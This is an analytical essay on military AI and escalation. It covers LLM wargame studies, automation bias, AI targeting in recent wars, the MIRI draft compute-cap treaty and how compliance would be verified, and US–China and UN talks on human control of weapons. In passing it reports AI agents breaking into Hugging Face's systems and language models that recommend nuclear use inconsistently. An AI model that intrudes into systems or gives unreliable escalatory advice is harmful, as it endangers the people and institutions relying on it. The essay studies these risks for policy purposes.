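In nearly all these experiments the model makes the decision. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use, so a model in actual use would be advising an official who can ignore it. Panda and Reddie think games between models should not be treated as evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, makes a similar criticism of abstract scenarios and recommends concrete ones, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030.

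A fixed list of options may leave out things a real official could do, such as wait, ask for more information or call an ally. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their crisis questions with "None of the above" on the list, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all the topics tested, the alternatives the models gave mostly combined options or attached conditions, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure. Reviewers could match most of these answers to an option the model had usually chosen anyway, so the lists had probably not distorted the results much. Human wargames are an imperfect standard too, because games push people to act more than real life does, as League and Dawson point out.

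Even a model that only advises could do harm if its advice is unreliable. When Jensen and colleagues asked models the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something else in others. The figure was 42 per cent for DeepSeek, the least consistent model. Two officers could ask the same system the same question and take conflicting advice to their commander, and an officer who asked only once would not see the inconsistency. Consistency would not make the advice safe, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

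The advice also varied by country, with models recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because states do have different nuclear doctrines. But intelligence officers might use such a model to predict an enemy's next move. If it exaggerated how readily North Korea makes nuclear threats, they would find a false alarm about a North Korean launch more believable.

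How much harm bad advice does depends on how people respond to it, and there are few experiments on this. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players commanded forces with autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they allowed their forces, which suggests that commanders might deliberately loosen human control in a crisis. One wargame cannot show how often either would happen, and the RAND researchers recommended playing through more scenarios and checking whether new weapons could cause escalation.

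In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, first by themselves and then, in most cases, with advice from an AI program or a human analyst. This let them see when the advice changed people's minds. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results fit Horowitz's theory that the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous, although the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

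Members of the public answering a survey may also behave differently from soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares them with people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The West Point group was less prone to automation bias, and its views of AI were better calibrated. The researchers describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they conclude that training can reduce this bias. They add that senior leaders can also create danger by making bad decisions about how their organization uses AI, as the Army's did with Patriot.

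### AI in Iran, Ukraine and Gaza

Wang (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post article *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the US military used AI more extensively in the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran than in any previous war. One of its tools was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which collects and analyses data from many sources and recommends possible operations. A person therefore decides whether to act on Maven's recommendation, but might study it for an hour or approve it in seconds.

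Some of the most detailed public claims about human checks on AI targeting come from Gaza. In 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants as targets. Unnamed intelligence officers said they had sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a person approved every strike but relied mostly on the program's output.

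Mistakes like these kill civilians in a war that has already begun. They also cause escalation if they bring another state into the fighting or lead the enemy to use more dangerous weapons. A Ukrainian raid in June 2025 came closer to this, when drones attacked air bases deep inside Russia and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that AI had guided some of the drones after they lost contact with their operators. Russia responded with heavy conventional attacks but did not use nuclear weapons. Ukrainian officers had planned the raid for about 18 months, so AI helped to carry out a human decision and did not cause the escalation that followed.

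Tracing an escalation to AI would be harder in most other cases. An investigator would need to know what the system recommended, what the commander would have done without it, and how the enemy interpreted the result. Armed forces seldom publish such records during a war. The Patriot shootings are unusually well documented because the victims were allies and official inquiries followed.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, in November 2026 that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, widen or prolong a war. He expects fatal AI mistakes to continue until a catastrophe makes everyone reconsider. He also worries that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if nobody has defined which decisions belong to people. He said this work should be done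 before a disaster happens.

Most experiments with language models do not trace how an AI error could lead to escalation. A model that orders a nuclear strike while playing an imaginary president shows little about how a tired officer would handle a mistaken recommendation from a targeting program, or how an enemy would respond without knowing whether the attack was deliberate. A more realistic test would put human officers on both sides, give one side an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, and record how often somebody catches the error before the other side retaliates.

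## What would limits on compute and laboratories change?

Building a leading AI model has so far taken thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a town uses, while an army can train the software that steers a drone on a single powerful computer. Limits on compute could therefore slow the development of leading models but would do little to restrict drone software. Compute is also easier to monitor than the ideas researchers carry across borders, because a government can count a rival's chips and photograph the power lines that supply them.

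Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* why counting AI chips is feasible. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

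A cap on compute can work by slowing banned training runs. An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in practice during training, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 chips about 12 days and 16 chips about two years. If inspectors watch every large group of chips, anyone breaking the cap would have to use groups so small that a banned run would take years.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft treaty with 15 articles. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, because they fear it could wipe out humanity. They see a lower risk of war as a further benefit, and admit that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it.

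The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²² FLOP, it could train without restriction. To limit how much companies could improve existing models, the draft would also ban further training of those models beyond 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and because better algorithms will make each run more productive. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its makers could not legally build it again from scratch under the cap.

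Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house it at a site open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Each government would have to submit a register of these groups within 120 days, with the location and number of the chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

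An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would run the agreement. If someone reported a secret data centre, the Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year in each country. However, the Council could order an inspection only by consensus, so Washington and Beijing could each block one on its own territory. To partly make up for this, the draft has both countries run their own checks with satellites and spies, and forbids them to hide anything from each other's satellites. But a government that vetoed an inspection would look guilty even if it were only protecting military secrets.

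Article XII covers enforcement. Given credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with a treaty behind it, with the advantage of a clearer threshold for attack. Mazarr complained that MAIM had no obvious threshold, whereas a hidden group of 5,000 chips is a definite breach. I still doubt that signing Article XII would make a nuclear power accept the bombing of its data centre calmly. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also use its Council seat to block any ruling that the attack was unjustified.

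### How inspectors would check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would have to check that declared chips are doing what their owners claim and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. The researchers propose six methods, each of which might eventually do both by itself.

| Method | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
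| Security features inside chips | Log what each chip has computed | Unsolved technical problems, and governments may not trust the suppliers |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Unsolved technical problems, and checking needs a separate set of trusted computers |
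| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistent stories | Depends on whether people can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Find hidden sites and projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices in the first three rows, and Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get round them until there is much more research. The other three methods are nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. The MIRI draft would use this approach by stationing people and cameras at data centres and switching off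 any chips they could not check.

As one fairly simple precaution, inspectors could fit slow cables between chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so slow cables would make large training runs impractical but let a company keep serving its customers. This works for the algorithms of 2025, but later ones might need less communication between chips.

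The two proposals also differ in scale. Baker and colleagues wrote about rules for thousands of chips running for months, while 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI cap in 12 days. Inspectors enforcing that cap would need to detect much smaller violations than the six methods are meant to catch.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who think traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly, argued that inspectors could not tell military from civilian AI without intrusive inspections of both. A cap on all large training runs would remove the need to tell them apart, but the inspections would still be intrusive. Under the MIRI draft, an American company would have to show Chinese inspectors its code and training data, and the international body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they had seen. The draft would allow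 lighter inspections at sensitive military and intelligence sites, the places a rival would worry about most. Vaynman and Volpe therefore seem too pessimistic about counting chips, but right to doubt that inspectors could easily find out what the chips are doing.

### How a cap would weaken the motive for war

In the bargaining model, a declining state attacks when the rising state's expected gain in power outweighs the losses from a war. A cap on both states makes that gain smaller. In the earlier example, where war would cause each side losses worth a tenth of the stakes, the declining state attacked because it expected its rival's chance of winning to rise from 50 to 95 per cent. With the same losses, it would not attack if it expected that chance to stay below about 73 per cent. A cap therefore does not have to keep the two states equal to prevent an attack.

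The margin is smaller if the declining state expects an attack to have a low cost. If it thought it could wreck its rival's project at a cost of 0.05, it would keep the peace only while it expected the rival's chance to stay below about 68 per cent.

Doubts about cheating can revive the fear. Suppose the rival's later chance of winning would be 60 per cent if both sides obeyed a cap, but 95 per cent if the rival had a secret project. If war would cost each side a tenth of the stakes, the declining state would attack once it thought a secret project more than about 38 per cent likely. If an attack would cost it only a twentieth of the stakes, the threshold would fall to about 23 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that verification need not be perfect to remove the reason for war. A blocked inspection could still be dangerous, because it could turn a mild suspicion into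 a strong one.

Verification must also make cheating unattractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. If a state caught cheating early gets only 2, because its rival starts racing too, then cheating does worse on average than obeying when the chance of early detection is above one half. They warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the one-half threshold means little. But detection helps only if it comes before the cheating state has built up a useful lead.

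US chip controls restrict China and many other countries, but not the United States. If they work, they increase the American lead that China fears, so they may strengthen China's motive to race, which a shared cap on compute would weaken.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

A compute cap limits the number of operations, but better algorithms get more out of each one. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, a fixed cap allows 9 times as much effective training after two years. If the compute needed falls to a sixth every year, the cap allows 36 times as much. At the slower rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months while staying within a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

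Better algorithms also make small groups of chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues plan to find the largest groups first, on a timetable that roughly matches how long a group of each size would need to complete a banned training run. They expect the smallest groups to take up to two years to find, despite the draft's 120-day deadline. The last two columns show how quickly the same chips could train an equally capable model two years later.

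| Number of H100s | Time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | When inspectors aim to have found groups this large | Equivalent run two years later, at 3 times a year | Equivalent run two years later, at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | 3 hours | 47 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 13 days | 3 days |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
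| 1 | 32 years | Never | 3.6 years | 11 months |

The bottom two rows are the most worrying, because the draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an end point where one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and compute limits would probably become infeasible.

Nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found they improve by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, while *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. It found reductions by a factor of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10 a year, but it had few cases and calls the method quite unreliable. If algorithms improved by a factor of 60 a year, a fixed cap on compute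 would be nearly useless, because it would allow 3,600 times as much effective training after two years.

Some evidence suggests that a cap on compute would also slow progress in algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured progress may come from the growth in compute, which rose about fourfold a year for notable models. Some methods are better only at large scale. Most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two such changes, the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If researchers could no longer run larger experiments, they might find fewer improvements of this kind. The evidence is partly extrapolated, though, so a government worried about its rival would be unwise to count on a slowdown.

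An agency could keep lowering the cap, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes. To offset threefold annual progress, it would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. In the MIRI draft, officials could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Each cut would also bring the cap closer to the amount of compute that universities and small companies use.

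Scher and colleagues would therefore limit laboratories as well as chips. They would ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and allow work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Developers could use only methods from an approved list in training runs above 10²² FLOP, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had broken the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to follow.

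The restrictions on research are the least convincing part of the draft. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method without building anything a satellite could see. A single discovery can also matter a great deal. One study they cite found that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. Banning open publication and funding would still slow most researchers, because they want to work legally, but it would do much less to stop a government that had secretly hired a small team.

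### Cheating and breakout

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1 per cent of the lower figure stayed hidden, those 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in 12 days. A government that asked for an explanation could wait five days for an answer and another day for access, even if the Council agreed to an inspection immediately.

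But breaking the cap would not by itself give anyone a decisive advantage, since companies have already trained dozens of models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The same 1,000 chips would need about 32 years to complete a run a thousand times larger. Small-scale cheating is therefore dangerous mainly if it is combined with better algorithms, or if a rival discovers it and suspects larger violations.

Breakout is the more serious problem. A government could expel the inspectors and use its registered data centres for training. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap, in about four months. Its rivals would see the inspectors leave, so they would have much clearer warning than they have today, but they would have only about four months to negotiate, join the race or attack.

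The draft would require a state to give a year's notice before leaving and to surrender or disable its large groups of chips first. A state leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions, such as switches that would let either side shut down the other's chips, or data centres in third countries. Destroying the chips would delay such a state far longer, perhaps by a decade or more, but the world would lose the chips' other uses. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on monitoring, which gives up some protection against war in exchange for the benefits of existing AI.

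Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft agreement would deny chips to countries that refused to join, and if that failed, it would allow members to attack their AI projects. A cap could therefore reduce the risk of war between the United States and China while making smaller wars to enforce it more likely.

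### What a cap leaves alone

A cap on new training would not restrict existing models. If one country had the best models when the cap took effect, it could keep using them, and its rivals could not legally train anything to match. They might see the agreement as a way to preserve that country's lead. Existing models could also become dangerous if they were good enough to do AI research themselves, since developers could use them to look for better algorithms without breaking the cap. Inspectors would then have to check what people used the models for, which is much harder than checking for new training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models were not obviously good enough for this to be a problem, but models have improved since.

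Most of the battlefield dangers would remain too. A day's training on one H100 can be enough to teach a small model to recognize vehicles in drone footage. That uses less than 10²⁰ FLOP, under a hundredth of the level at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring. Lowering the cap far enough to catch such models would mean policing ordinary computers. Patriot and the Soviet Perimeter system needed no large training runs. Armed forces could also keep using existing language models to summarize intelligence or recommend targets. At most, a cap might help indirectly, by making governments feel less threatened by the race and therefore less rushed to automate.

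### Promising restraint instead

A government could also try to calm its rivals without slowing its AI, an approach Patell and Guest call restraint. The United States would convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made doing so easy. A cap reduces the power a state could gain, whereas restraint tries to make misuse of that power less likely.

Patell and Guest identify two main difficulties. One, the power-shift problem, is that a promise or penalty that looks serious today may mean little to a state that AI has made vastly stronger. Suppose the rising state in the bargaining example deposited something valuable with a neutral country and would lose it by going to war. To prevent an attack, the deposit would have to be worth about 22 per cent of everything at stake. If AI then made the stakes ten times as valuable and the deposit kept its old value,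 it would be worth only about 2 per cent of them, far too little to prevent an attack.

The type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change, either because of an election or because power changes its leaders. No official has ever held that much power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how they would behave with it.

Because of these problems, some of the usual ways to show good intentions don't work. Governments often try to prove their sincerity by spending money, but an aggressive government would spend it too, because it would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war. Public promises are also weak, because voters might forgive a leader who broke a promise to an enemy and won, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the winner.

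Patell and Guest think a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word is more promising. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement now.

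Less drastic steps could begin sooner. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide how their models behave. No single step would be convincing, but Patell and Guest think several together might be enough. Rivals are unsure whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage and whether Washington would exploit it, so a modest change in their beliefs could keep them from attacking. Some steps could backfire, however. For example, new rules for weapons designed by AI might lead rivals to think such weapons were close.

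The strongest restraint would be to build AI systems that could not, or would not, help one country dominate another. Nobody knows how to make a model reliably refuse to give such help. Rivals would also need to know that no other powerful systems were hidden, and checking this might require tracking large amounts of American compute. A government that accepted inspections on that scale could also agree to cap its compute, and its rivals would then have less need to trust its future leaders.

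## What would limits on military use change?

A government that would never let foreign inspectors into its laboratories may still promise that people will decide when to open fire, because the promise requires little of the government and does not slow anyone's research. By December 2026, the United States and China had made two such promises and agreed to tell each other about AI accidents. A much larger group of countries had begun work on rules for autonomous weapons.

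| Measure | Form | Escalation path it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Published affirmation by the two leaders | A machine launching nuclear weapons by itself |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Agreement to set up a way of reporting AI incidents | An accident that the other side takes for an attack |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 19 November 2026 | Spoken, and described afterwards by Scott Bessent | A machine starting a major attack by itself |
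| Mandate on autonomous weapons, 21 November 2026 | Two years for experts to draft an instrument whose legal force is undecided | Perhaps accidents and flash escalation, depending on the text |

### The order to launch

The 2024 statement came out of talks that had started badly. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials at a meeting in Geneva that year wanted to discuss AI that escapes control, but the Chinese delegation treated this as an academic question and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Nuclear launch was an easier subject because neither government seemed eager to let a machine make that decision. In Peru that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

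The Los Angeles Times reports that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, while CNAS describes a commitment that people would always make the final decision. The published wording is closer to the CNAS account and much narrower than the Los Angeles Times account. It would let AI detect an attack, judge how serious it was, recommend a response and transmit the order, provided that a leader approved the launch. In the earlier example, where only 9 per cent of the alarms were real, a president who believed a false one and ordered a launch would have kept the promise. The statement therefore rules out a machine that launches by itself but does nothing about false warnings or automation bias. The American commitment of 2022 was wider, because it also covered the actions that inform the president's decision.

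In 2025 most UN members voted for a resolution that would reach further, demanding human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. The UN recorded 118 votes in favour, 44 abstentions and nine votes against, from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, notes that every nuclear weapons state either abstained or voted against, so China, which is not among the nine, abstained.

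The American, British and French votes look odd because all three countries had promised in 2022 to keep nuclear decisions under human control. They may object less to the rule than to other countries writing it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's complaint that another resolution, from the same year as these votes, "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards central control of the technology.

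Russia and North Korea are more worrying opponents. Russia inherited Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law could mean standing orders to officers rather than launch by machine, but Michael Horowitz expects North Korea to be among the states most tempted by automation. Neither country is a party to the Biden–Xi statement.

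The two camps did not move much closer in 2026. In October, India told a UN committee that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. That is roughly the narrow American–Chinese wording. At a meeting in December, 75 states that had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed countries to keep their arsenals under full human control. None of the nine attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

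### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding could be the more useful of the two promises because it covers more than nuclear weapons, and a war between the United States and China would probably begin with ships, aircraft and cyberattacks. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so our knowledge of its content depends on what Bessent told CNBC.

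He described it in two ways. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The first version would require navies to change how they defend their ships, because some of their guns and missiles can already fire at incoming missiles automatically. The second would change very little. Flash escalation could happen from start to finish without anyone breaking that rule, because a ship that jams an unfamiliar drone has not begun a major operation, and neither has a drone that responds by calling in others.

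"Involved" is also a weaker word than "in control". The Israeli officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza were involved in every strike, and so was the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado.

That same week, at talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, American diplomats said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of such weapons, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on the Guardian's reporting. This adds only a little evidence, because the diplomats described a discussion rather than an agreement, and their account also came from Washington.

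CNAS proposed in May 2026 that officials from both countries work out what human control means in practice, beginning with nuclear operations, and extend their talks to conventional weapons. The officials would have to decide which operations are major and what an officer must know before approving one. Without answers, each government can believe that it is keeping its word while the other is breaking it, and they might discover the misunderstanding only in a crisis.

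### Telling the other side about an accident

The incident channel is meant to help when one country's AI does something that looks like an attack by its government. The two sides have not agreed on what they would report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

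Triolo points out that before the first message can go out, each government needs a law or rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a message, and each needs technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that the leaders themselves should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command and control.

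These examples mostly involve companies' AI systems, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A channel designed around them might miss the accidents most likely to lead to war, such as a naval drone firing on a foreign ship. Armed forces would have to agree to report those as well, and they are more secretive than companies. The telephone lines they already have for talking to each other have not always helped. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

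Even a government that answers may not believe what it hears. Suppose a Chinese system hits an American ship, and Washington thinks it equally likely that the attack was deliberate or accidental. Beijing sends a message calling it an accident. It would always do so after a real accident, but perhaps also six times in ten after a deliberate attack, so the chance that the attack was deliberate falls only from 50 to about 38 per cent. If Beijing also hands over convincing computer logs, which it could produce only one time in ten after a deliberate attack, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

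The channel is therefore much more valuable if it carries evidence, but logs of that kind would show a rival how the weapon works. Triolo similarly says that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

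### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

The widest negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons and finish it by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

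Russia led the opposition. It argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. It also delayed the start by demanding limits on the participation of the European Union and campaign groups. The United States also resisted binding rules and had asked for five more years of work, but diplomats told the Guardian that its delegation, unlike Russia's, was looking for a compromise.

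In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. By his account, the majority first gave up a clear commitment to a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. By 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Ninety minutes later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

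Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because each can still veto binding rules when the experts finish. His view of the likely outcome is more persuasive, because even if the experts recommend a binding protocol, governments will again have to adopt it by consensus, and neither objector has changed its position.

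Several American allies also preferred a non-binding text. Reports based on the Guardian's coverage name Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Germany's position is less clear. According to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, its foreign ministry said it was ready to help negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting something weaker.

China said it supported a new protocol or was open to one, which puts it with the majority, but it has defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2018 paper it listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could expand their own abilities beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that, so if Beijing still uses this definition, it can support a ban without giving up anything it plans to build.

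The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on all others. A ban on unpredictable weapons would reduce the risk of an accident that looks like an attack. A ban on targeting people would protect soldiers and civilians but do less to prevent escalation between great powers, because machines that fire at ships, aircraft and missiles are most likely to trigger responses from each other. The restrictions on those machines would matter more for preventing escalation, especially limits on where and for how long they may operate.

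The experts' starting text already lacks several safeguards. In September 2026, American and Russian delegates removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. Head Topics adds that the text has no provisions on whether the weapons are predictable and reliable, or on whether investigators could trace what they did. The text also leaves out AI that only selects targets for people to attack, as in Gaza. Governments can discuss such systems elsewhere. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first UN meeting devoted to military AI in general, held in June 2026, as an "informal exchange".

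The states that want a treaty could write one without Russia and the United States. That is how the 2008 ban on cluster bombs came about, after talks under the CCW had stalled. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster bombs in their war. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might shame some governments into restraint, but it would not bind the countries whose weapons are most likely to face each other in a crisis.

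### A setting that inspectors cannot see

Satellites can photograph a missile silo and inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but human control of a weapon leaves no comparable physical evidence. A Patriot launcher looks the same in automatic mode as in semi-automatic mode, with the same radar, missiles and crew. An inspector in the control cabin could confirm that the system was in semi-automatic mode, and the crew could change the mode a minute later.

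Inspectors would learn more from the weapon's code, but no army would want to show it to an enemy, who could use it to find ways of deceiving or jamming the weapon. The army could also install different software the day after an inspection. Changing a whole fleet of drones might take only an update, while a secret data centre takes months and a great deal of electricity to build.

Outsiders could look for indirect signs that weapons were being used without human approval. If a ship returned fire within a fifth of a second, no person had approved the shot, but this sign would appear only once the shooting had started. A unit with 1,000 attack drones and five control stations could not have people studying every target, but that would not prove what the drones were allowed to do without an operator.

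In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check afterward whether a person had authorized an attack. Each time someone did, the weapon system would save what the operator saw and the command they gave. It would then calculate a short code from that file and send only the code to an international body, so the file would stay secret. After a disputed strike, inspectors could ask for the file and check it against the code, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the file.

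This would make it hard to invent an operator afterwards. It would not prove that the operator had thought about the decision, since a hurried approval produces as good a record as a careful one. A state could also keep a second set of weapons, or a second mode, that recorded nothing. The proposal would work best for isolated incidents in peacetime, when a government wanted to show that its weapon had malfunctioned, and the incident channel needs that kind of evidence.

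### Why a government might keep the rule anyway

A state may obey an unverifiable rule if breaking it would hurt the state itself. CNAS argues that Washington and Beijing share an interest in avoiding unintended escalation, and that their interests align this closely on few other subjects in AI policy. It concedes that China has a poor record of keeping agreements, such as the 2015 cybersecurity deal, in which both governments promised not to hack companies for commercial secrets. That record is a somewhat weaker guide to whether China would keep to the nuclear statement, because stealing secrets benefits the thief, while a machine that might launch missiles by mistake endangers the country that owns it.

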